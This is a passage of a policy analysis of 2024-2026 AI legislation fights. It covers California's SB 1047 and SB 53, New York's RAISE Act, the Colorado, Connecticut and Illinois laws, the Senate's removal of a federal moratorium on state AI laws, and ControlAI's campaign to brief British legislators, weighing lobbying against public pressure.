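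Opponents failed to stop the bill in the legislature. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, and the first Assembly vote in August was 41 to 9. But they then had to persuade only Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also said it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when no one was using the model for anything risky. OpenAI had made a similar argument to EU officials two years earlier.

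Newsom's complaint that the bill covered only very large models can't fully explain his veto, because the law he signed a year later has the same limit. His objection to strict standards fits that law better, since it mostly requires companies to publish information. He also rejected one of the business lobby's main arguments, writing that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

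The opponents got the decision they wanted, and lobbying is a plausible cause. But Newsom had his own reason to be careful with the industry. He pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor may want to keep them in the state even without lobbying.

### SB 53, a year later

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote SB 1047, then used the report for a new bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor." Newsom signed it in September 2025.

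SB 1047 would have required safety testing before release and held developers responsible for harm, according to The Hill. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. Wiener called SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

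Legislators also loosened SB 53's requirements for smaller companies, partly because the tech industry asked them to, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill*. An earlier version of the bill held smaller companies to the same safety requirements as larger ones, but under the final version, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue only have to publish general information.

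Anthropic changed its position the most, from lobbying against SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53 shortly before it passed. It said the new bill would put in place standards it already followed (IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*). The law therefore required little change from Anthropic and put pressure on competitors with weaker practices. This is also a reason not to count the endorsement as a victory for campaigners, because the bill had changed much more than the company had.

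Sources disagree on whether the other big companies publicly opposed SB 53. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says OpenAI and Meta did not, while Government Technology lists them among the bill's most vocal opponents. After the signing, Meta called the law "a positive step" and OpenAI also responded politely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, two trade associations that count some of these companies as members, had asked Newsom for a veto, an arrangement that can benefit a company whatever the governor decides.

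The closest measure of public opinion at the time is Carnegie California's (2025) survey of 1,601 Californians, which ended that July. Respondents believed the government should require companies to test their most advanced systems for safety and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm. SB 53 required such a plan but left out the testing that SB 1047 would have required.

The expert report probably did more than a public campaign to get SB 53 signed. The law follows the report's recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers, and the report gave Newsom a way to sign a safety bill without reversing himself. The campaign for SB 1047 may still have helped indirectly. It drew more attention to Newsom's veto, and he promised in his veto message that California would not abandon its responsibility to act. But he was already asking for more evidence, so he might have convened the experts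 anyway.

### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. New York's governor can delay a decision on a controversial bill until the end of the year while negotiating changes with its sponsors. The legislature then passes those changes as "chapter amendments," according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*.

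In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of New York's RAISE Act with a near copy of California's SB 53. She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)). The sponsors negotiated some stricter terms, Hochul signed the bill on December 19, and the legislature passed the agreed changes in early 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two texts.

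| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million and $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | A special section for developers' employees and contractors | Section removed |
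| Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| Companies with the main duties | Those spending over $100 million on computing power for training, including over $5 million on one model | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |

The change to which companies the law covers could matter a great deal. A startup can raise billions from investors and train a very powerful model before it earns much revenue. The original test would have covered such a startup, as well as some Chinese companies with lower revenue, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

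Lobbyists had a good argument for rewriting New York's bill, which was that companies needed the same rules in every state. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that they negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's SB 53 before Hochul signed it. This made their earlier work in California more valuable, because a compromise they had helped weaken there became the starting point in New York.

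The industry also advertised. In November, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future began running 30-second ads aimed at policymakers, according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). The ads called for AI standards that would protect children and jobs and let American companies win. There is no good evidence that they changed Hochul's position, though she may well have seen them. The private negotiations are easier to connect to the final text, since the lobbyists asked for California's wording and she proposed it.

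The sponsors did win some concessions. Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days to report an incident, but the sponsors got the deadline back down to 72 hours. They also won a new state office that can write further rules and that every large developer must help fund. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, and Bores said they had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs" to wipe the bill out. Both had an interest in presenting a heavily reduced bill as a win, though it was stronger than California's law in several respects.

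Public support may explain why Hochul wanted to sign some version of the bill. When she signed, she wrote on X that the federal government didn't care about protecting people from the harms of AI and that she did. She probably wouldn't have advertised the law that way if she had expected voters to dislike it. But she could claim the same credit for a version without annual audits, since few voters would know that the bill had ever contained them.

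### Colorado and Connecticut

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. It is not a frontier AI law, but it shows that a strict law can still be contested after it passes. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite his reservations, and attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

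On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026), the new law removed the requirements for risk programs and impact assessments, and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. Companies must instead notify people when AI materially influences an important decision, and give them more information if the decision goes against them.

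Lobbying is only one of several possible reasons. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block the old law, and the U.S. Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On April 27, a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law, and legislators introduced the replacement four days later (McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026)). Broadband Breakfast says no court had ruled on the lawsuits by then, presumably because the order didn't decide whether the law was constitutional.

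A bipartisan committee had recommended the changes before the order, so the order can't have been the original cause. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces that committee to wider concerns about overregulation, including the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's delay of its own rules. The lawsuit and the approaching June 30 start date more likely explain why the legislature succeeded in 2026 after failing the year before.

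Connecticut's Senate passed AI bills in 2024 and 2025, but both died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. In 2026, a new bill, SB 5, passed the House by 131 to 17 and the Senate by 32 to 4, according to CT Mirror (2026).

SB 5 had changed in two ways that Lamont liked. It replaced the earlier plan for a single set of rules for all high-risk AI with narrower requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Its author, Senator James Maroney, also added proposals that Lamont had requested, including limits on children's use of social media and a program that lets companies test new products under state supervision. A veto would have blocked Lamont's proposals too.

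Trade associations tried to stop the bill anyway. CCIA testified against it in March and asked for a veto on May 7, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). NetChoice (2026) had asked for a veto on May 6. Lamont signed the bill in late May.

Public opinion may have helped here through the choice of topic. Children's online safety was among the public's main worries in Annenberg's survey, and Lamont's office emphasized children when he agreed to sign. But Maroney's deal with Lamont is enough to explain why the bill passed in 2026 and not in 2025.

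### Illinois keeps the audits

Illinois's SB 315 is modeled on the frontier AI laws of California and New York, but it also requires an independent auditor to check every year, starting in 2028, whether each large developer is following its own safety plan. The state Senate passed the bill by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (CBS News' *Pritzker to sign Illinois bill aimed at artificial intelligence accountability*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

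Opponents used the argument that had worked in New York. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, complained that the audits broke the principle of three states following the same framework (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress argued that there were no certified auditors or agreed standards for them to apply.

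OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill this time. The nonprofit Secure AI helped shape it, and Secure AI, Anthropic, a state agency and Senate Republicans influenced the amendments. These moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified who could act as an auditor and that the law created no civil liability. Direct lobbying therefore shaped the bill's content in Illinois as well, but some of the lobbyists wanted the audits to work.

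The companies' support probably made it easier for legislators to vote yes, but it doesn't show that the companies had given in to public pressure. OpenAI told a committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could together create a "de facto national direction of travel." State legislators estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market, so similar rules there could spare the companies from dealing with many different ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the audit requirement relatively modest, because auditors don't have to judge whether a company's safety plan is any good.

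News about AI had changed too. Legislators mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had called too powerful to release to the public, and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. These events could have made audits seem more necessary in May 2026 than when Hochul negotiated New York's law the previous December. They are a strong alternative explanation to the influence of Secure AI or the companies.

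The sponsors announced the bill on May 13, and the legislature passed it by the end of the month. That left the safety groups little time to organize a mass campaign around the audits, even if they had wanted one.

### Passage and content

The six bills partly fit a common view that public support determines whether a bill passes, while lobbying determines what is in it.

| Bill | Public support | Attention and mass campaign | Lobbying for | Lobbying against | What the bill lost | Outcome |
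|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | About 60% in polls with both sides' arguments | Heavy news coverage; supporters publicized polls; number of calls and letters unknown | Safety groups, AI researchers, a union | OpenAI, trade associations, some members of Congress | Some of its original terms, including on oversight | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | General support for tests and safety plans | Size of any campaign unknown | Anthropic | CCIA, Chamber of Progress and others | SB 1047's testing and liability rules; most duties for smaller companies | Signed |
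| New York RAISE Act | National majorities for more regulation | Some national attention to Bores; size of any campaign unknown | Sponsors negotiated with the governor | Tech and AI lobbyists | Audits, ban on unsafe releases, most of the penalties | Signed, then rewritten |
| Colorado AI Act | National majorities for more regulation | Size of any campaign unknown | EPIC criticized the rewrite | xAI and the Justice Department, in court | Risk programs, impact assessments, duty of care | Replaced before it took effect |
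| Connecticut SB 5 | National majorities for more regulation | Size of any campaign unknown | State attorney general | CCIA, NetChoice | The broad framework of earlier bills | Signed |
| Illinois SB 315 | National majorities for more regulation | About two weeks from announcement to passage | Secure AI, Anthropic, OpenAI | TechNet, NetChoice, CCIA and others | One year of delay | Signed with audits |

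Trade associations asked governors to veto SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 5, but only SB 1047 was vetoed. They had more success weakening bills. By the time SB 53 and SB 5 reached the governors, both were much milder than the earlier bills that had failed.

A bill's content affects whether it becomes law. Suppose a bill's strictness is scored from 0 to 10, and a governor will sign anything up to 6. Lobbyists persuade the governor to lower that limit to 4. If the legislature passes a bill that scores 5, the governor vetoes it, and the lobbyists seem to have blocked it. If the sponsor first weakens the bill to 4, it becomes law, and the same lobbying seems to have changed only its content. Public pressure that raised the limit to 5 would save the whole bill in the first case and a few clauses in the second.

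SB 1047 and the RAISE Act may have ended differently mostly because the two governors had different options. Newsom had to sign or veto the text the legislature sent him. Hochul could agree to sign if the sponsors accepted a different text, and they preferred a weaker law to a veto. The industry might have had about the same influence in both states, even though SB 1047 died and the RAISE Act became law.

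Public support also doesn't explain the timing well. There is no sign that opinion in Connecticut changed enough between 2025 and 2026 to turn a veto threat into a signature. Broad support may be why legislators kept reintroducing these bills, and why governors who rejected one version wanted another they could sign. If so, it had its effect slowly, over several sessions, while lobbyists and sponsors settled what each version contained.

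Illinois is the clearest exception to the common view, because lobbying probably helped the bill pass and kept a strict clause in it. Large companies and safety advocates were on the same side in Illinois, but apparently not on the audits in New York's RAISE Act. Because the comparison covers only two states, the effect of the companies' support can't be separated from the effects of the news about Mythos or the different governors.

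There is less evidence on mass campaigns. News reports and legal summaries of these bills describe testimony, letters from organizations and negotiations with governors, but contain little about calls from constituents. To estimate what such calls added, researchers would need to know how many each office received, when they arrived and whether callers asked for a particular clause. The timing would matter especially in New York, where the legislature voted in June but the decisive negotiations over the text took place in December, so a campaign that disbanded after the vote would have missed them.

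## The attempts in Congress to stop state AI laws

While state legislators negotiated with their governors, Congress nearly blocked their AI laws. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In that form, the bill would have kept California, New York and Illinois from enforcing the frontier AI laws they later passed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium, after a day in which a conservative talk show urged its audience to phone their senators. Reporters covered that day almost hour by hour, so it is easier than usual to trace who pressured whom, and when.

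### A moratorium inside a budget bill

In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed the idea of stopping state AI laws, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, raised it at a hearing in May 2025. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, publicly supported it.

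Accounts differ on how hard the largest companies pushed. The Verge's *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* reported that OpenAI lobbied openly for a moratorium, citing California's SB 1047 as an example of what could go wrong, while Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple stayed largely quiet. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the backers. Both may be right, because a company can support a provision privately or through a trade association without answering a reporter's questions.

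Organized opposition grew only after the House vote, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted on June 3 that she had voted for the 940-page bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium. She threatened to vote no if the Senate sent the bill back with the moratorium still in it, and Republicans had few votes to spare in the House.

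In the Senate, Republican leaders were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. A Senate rule keeps provisions with no real effect on the budget out of such bills, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium so that states that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million in new federal funding. Opponents then warned that the text also put the whole $42 billion federal broadband program at risk, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). That gave senators from rural states a reason to object even if they had no opinion on AI.

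### The deal that lasted a day

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been the most vocal Republican critic of the moratorium. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version that would last five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Tennessee has a voice and likeness law, the ELVIS Act, which Nashville's music industry had championed. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* relays a Politico report that Blackburn also hoped the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her own bill, the Kids Online Safety Act.

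The exemptions came with a condition that, critics said, still barred states from enforcing any law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. On Sunday night the legal research group LawAI argued in a published analysis that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, and Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, rejected the deal the same day.

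*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's report for The Verge, is the main source for the rest of Monday's events. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist close to Trump, phoned Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts *War Room*. Davis wanted the show's first hour to attack what he called "AI amnesty." After Davis appeared on the show, Bannon spoke to Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she left the deal. By 2 p.m. tech lobbyists had heard that she would try to remove the moratorium. At 8 p.m. she confirmed that she had abandoned the deal, and an hour later she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, filed an amendment to strike the moratorium. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, then joined them.

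Supporters of the moratorium hoped that Trump would endorse the compromise overnight, which would have made it easier for Republicans to vote for it. He said nothing, and the Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m.

### What 99 to 1 measures

The moratorium had far more support in the Senate than the final count suggests. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. Nguyen expected every Democrat to vote against the moratorium, along with Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, two Republicans who had already said they opposed it. That made 49 of the 51 votes needed to remove it. Blackburn became the fiftieth and Collins the fifty-first.

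Once the deal had failed, Cruz himself voted to remove the provision. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors a single national standard, said Republican leaders had planned a 100–0 vote to reunite their members before the vote on the whole bill. That bill passed the same day by 51 to 50, so the leaders could not risk a lasting quarrel. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider bill, voted no, so the vote was not unanimous. Chilson called the result "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. Chilson had a reason to play down the defeat, but Cruz's vote is hard to explain except as part of the plan Chilson described.

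More Republicans might have voted against Cruz in a contested vote, and Davis said at the time that more than three were ready to. Nobody can check this, because the leaders arranged the vote so that no one had to take a side. The opponents were two votes short at the start of Monday by the only reported count, a gap small enough that a little pressure of any kind can decide the outcome.

### Calls, texts and letters

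Davis told Nguyen that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their home state senators." These are his own figures, and they are modest for a national campaign. If the callers were spread evenly across the states and each contacted both senators, each senator heard from 60 people. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) reports that the federation's members and many others also phoned, so the true number was higher and not all the callers were Bannon's listeners.

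Even sixty callers may worry a Republican senator who thinks they vote in primaries. But if the lobbyists were right by 2 p.m. that Blackburn was backing out, a good part of the calls came too late to change her mind. Evening calls could only have kept her from reversing herself or influenced her colleagues.

The number of people taking part does not seem to have mattered much by itself. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* publicized a petition to the Senate with more than 60,000 names. That is twenty times as many people as Davis claimed, but the main accounts of the last day do not credit the petition.

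The private contacts are at least as good an explanation for Blackburn's reversal. LawAI's analysis gave her a specific reason to think she had made a bad bargain. In a statement that closely followed the analysis, she said the language was not acceptable to the people who most needed protection. She said big technology companies could go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Davis made the same three complaints to the Trump administration, about children, copyright and the treatment of conservatives. But these complaints were common among Republicans, and Blackburn's office denies that Bannon persuaded her.

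Bannon's conversation with the senator is hard to classify as either lobbying or campaigning. He spoke to her directly by phone, but he offered her his audience, and he would have had much less to offer without listeners who would make the calls.

Davis also texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral, despite what Davis described as heavy pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. This may have mattered more than all the calls, because a public endorsement from Trump could have kept the support of several Republicans. Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "terrific." But only Davis links Trump's silence to those texts. Trump wanted the whole bill passed by July 4 and had little to gain from a fight over one clause.

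Republican state officials had been objecting for weeks. Nguyen counts letters from 37 state attorneys general and 17 governors, and MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* mentions another from more than 260 state lawmakers. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led the Republican governors. The letters were not enough by themselves, since Blackburn still made her deal on Sunday. But they let a Republican senator vote against the moratorium without appearing to side with the Democrats, which probably made every other kind of pressure more effective. Parents whose children had died after online harm also wrote to Congress, including Megan Garcia, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to suicide.

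None of this explains Collins, who cast the decisive vote by Nguyen's count and probably doesn't follow *War Room*. Republican staff members and tech lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the result. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which had also opposed the moratorium, gave them the credit too. People seldom credit others with a victory without reason, so his view is better evidence than Davis's own account. But many others were pressing the same senators, so "entirely" is too strong.

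The winning arguments had little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. Transformer credits AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation with much of the organizing, but describes the result as a victory for opponents of big technology companies. Its article says a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. Blackburn's behavior supports this view, since she accepted the deal while she believed it spared laws on children and performers.

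### Polls on preemption

Polls on preemption have produced opposite results, and each sponsor's results favor its own position. Common Sense Media published its results in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI*. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes preemption, published one poll in June 2025, which Bailey (2025) describes in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, and another in November. That same month TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, released *New Poll* (2025), with the exact questions in a separate file.

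| Sponsor | Date and sample | Proposal in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | May 2025, 1,022 voters | Preempt state AI regulation for ten years through the budget bill | 59% oppose; Republicans oppose it by 50% to 31% |
| Institute for Family Studies | June 18, 2025, 763 voters | Block states from regulating AI for ten years | 55% oppose, 18% support, 27% unsure |
| Institute for Family Studies | November 2025, voters | Block states from regulating AI through a military spending bill | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% unsure |
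| TechNet | November 22–24, 2025, 1,978 registered voters | A national policy, or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 71% national, 29% states |

The opponents asked about blocking state AI laws with nothing in return, which fairly described the moratorium. TechNet asked about replacing them with a national policy that did not exist. As with SB 1047, many voters who wanted federal rules did not want to give up state ones. Common Sense Media found that 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), even Republicans preferred federal to state leadership, by 48% to 15%.

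Few voters could have had firm views on the moratorium itself, since about a quarter had no opinion even after hearing the question. Polls like these probably served mainly to reassure Republican senators that a vote against the moratorium would not upset many Republican voters.

### One rulebook or fifty

The industry's argument starts with the number of state AI bills. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 in 2025, of which 131 became law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA president Matt Schruers told a Washington conference in December 2026 that some state requirements contradict each other. For example, a company may have to verify users' ages while facing limits on collecting the personal information needed to do so. Schruers said the costs fall hardest on small businesses, some of which might withdraw from states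 with difficult requirements. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium also argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China.

CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so more than nine-tenths of the estimate depends on CCIA's assumption that state laws hold adoption back (Broadband Breakfast).

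Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has had years to write national rules and hasn't. Eric Lucero, a Republican state lawmaker in Minnesota, pointed out that many industries already follow different rules in different places. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then settle direct conflicts, because federal law already overrides a state law that contradicts it.

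The industry's case is strongest where state laws conflict. If they differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. The frontier AI laws mostly differ in this way, because New York and Illinois based theirs on California's, so the fear of fifty incompatible state laws is a weak reason to override them. Schruers's complaint about age verification is a better reason, but it supports a narrow federal rule on that subject.

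### From Congress to the White House

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, expressed interest in adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Many of the same opponents objected, including Bannon, Hawley, Paul and Sanders (UnHerd, 2025). That attempt produced no statute either. It is weaker evidence than the July vote that public pressure works, because Scalise's side never published a text and Congress never voted on one.

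Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with AI laws considered "onerous" ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, a threat similar to the one in Cruz's provision. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws, including laws like Colorado's (Broadband Breakfast).

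An executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration has to win in court or get the state to back down, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia have pushed back. Defeating the moratorium in July 2025 therefore still left state laws with some protection. But the methods that had worked on senators were much less useful against the order. Trump cannot run for president again, nobody elects the lawyers on the task force, and there was no roll-call vote for callers to prepare for. Congress could overturn the order by passing a law, but Trump could veto it, and the difficulty of getting anything through Congress, which had helped the states in July, now made the order harder to overturn.

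Davis had also lost the advantage of private access to Trump, which depended on the president's goodwill and so could disappear quickly. In July Davis had helped to keep Trump silent, or at least believed so, but by December Trump was doing what Sacks and the technology companies had wanted.

The White House also lobbied state legislators directly. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, proposed a frontier AI law, HB 286. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and some chatbot companies to publish plans for protecting children. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House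 Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The bill then died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it, and both can be true, since sponsors often withdraw bills that have no chance. The letter to a party leader is the obvious explanation, although Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year and bills there also die for lack of time. If the letter did stop the bill, thousands of calls would have struggled to reverse that. In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in the primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. There is no good evidence that AI decided that race, but defying the White House on AI evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him. He plans to bring the bill back.

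### The FRONTIER Act and the change to a floor

The administration still wanted a statute, and on March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would freeze state rules for building AI for three years. It offered more in exchange than the 2025 moratorium had, because the largest developers would face federal duties, including independent audits every six months. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze.

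The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on July 23, covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. One clause would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their laws protecting minors and their general laws on subjects such as privacy. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters, according to Saxena.

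On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a new version with floor preemption. That would deny the industry most of what it wants from a federal law, since companies would still have to follow the strictest states' rules. Courts would also face the hard question of whether a state law is more protective than the federal one if it demands incident reports sooner but from fewer companies.

The state lawmakers' letter may have influenced the change, but it came five weeks before the bill was introduced, and the bill still included the clause. The midterm elections explain the timing better. In July Trahan needed a Republican partner to get a bill through a Republican House, but after November 3 she could expect a Democratic majority in January. Obernolte has not agreed to the new version, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. At the start of December 2026,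 she had not released the full text. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump could veto whatever passes.

California, New York and Illinois all put their frontier AI laws in place after July 2025, so a federal bill now has to deal with laws that did not exist when the Senate voted. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Whoever won over the last two senators on the night of the vote gave the states at least 17 months to legislate.

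## Briefings and emails in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, has been trying to win over British legislators since late 2024, both in private meetings and through emails from constituents. ControlAI uses both methods to get legislators to sign the same statement, so the campaign comes closer than any other to a direct comparison of lobbying and mass pressure. By May 5, 2026, 125 legislators had signed. Most seem to have signed because of ControlAI's own staff, and only a few because of constituents' emails alone. Seven months later, Parliament had not banned superintelligence, and the government had declined to support a bill that would.

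### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how she and her colleagues got meetings. At first she looked for legislators already interested in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to others without an introduction. If they didn't reply, she wrote again, because a busy legislator may only answer the emails at the top of the inbox that day. Those who accepted got a 45-minute briefing, usually from two members of staff.

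García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Members of the House of Commons (MPs) typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and members of the House of Lords (peers) often have fewer. The briefing therefore gave them information their offices couldn't easily produce, which is how Hall and Deardorff say lobbyists are most useful.

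The briefers begin with a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They give the legislator the list of signatories, so that he or she doesn't have to rely on the briefers' word alone. They then explain that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and don't fully understand how the trained systems work. They point out that engineers have to show that a bridge or an aircraft is safe before anyone uses it.

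The briefers also bring up public opinion in these private meetings, citing a YouGov poll run with ControlAI. In that poll, 79% of British respondents supported an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. ControlAI had an interest in the result, but an earlier survey also found that most British adults favored laws on AI.

Finally, the briefers ask the legislator to sign the campaign statement, which cites the experts' warning about extinction and adds that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security." It asks the Labour government to keep its manifesto promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems. It doesn't ask for a ban, so a signature is weaker evidence of support for ControlAI's main goal than it might seem. Even so, staff and MPs who saw the text early on predicted that nobody would sign anything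 containing the word "extinction."

After the meeting, the briefers ask for introductions to colleagues. They hold further meetings with some supporters to advise them on what to do next in Parliament.

### The count over time

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, updates the figures to February 2026. Of the 140 first briefings by then, 42% were with MPs, 35% with peers and 22% with members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Only staff attended 14 of them. The May count comes from a post by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good.

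| Date | Briefings so far | Signatories so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 legislators | About a third of those briefed |
| February 2026 | More than 150 meetings, including 140 first briefings | More than 100 |
| May 5, 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125, of whom 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures |

According to the forum post, the campaign started in December 2024, which makes it 16 months old in May 2026. García Martínez says the briefings and requests to sign began in September 2024 and became systematic in November. If the campaign is counted from September, it gained about 6 signatories a month instead of 8.

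García Martínez reports that recruitment became easier after 40 to 50 legislators had signed, because supporters introduced their colleagues and signing looked less risky. The figures roughly support her. If about 25 had signed by mid-May 2025 and the total passed 100 around December, the campaign gained about 11 signatures a month. Growth then slowed to about 5 a month until May 2026. The most willing legislators may have signed first, or the staff may have turned to other work, such as drafting legislation.

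### What each signature took

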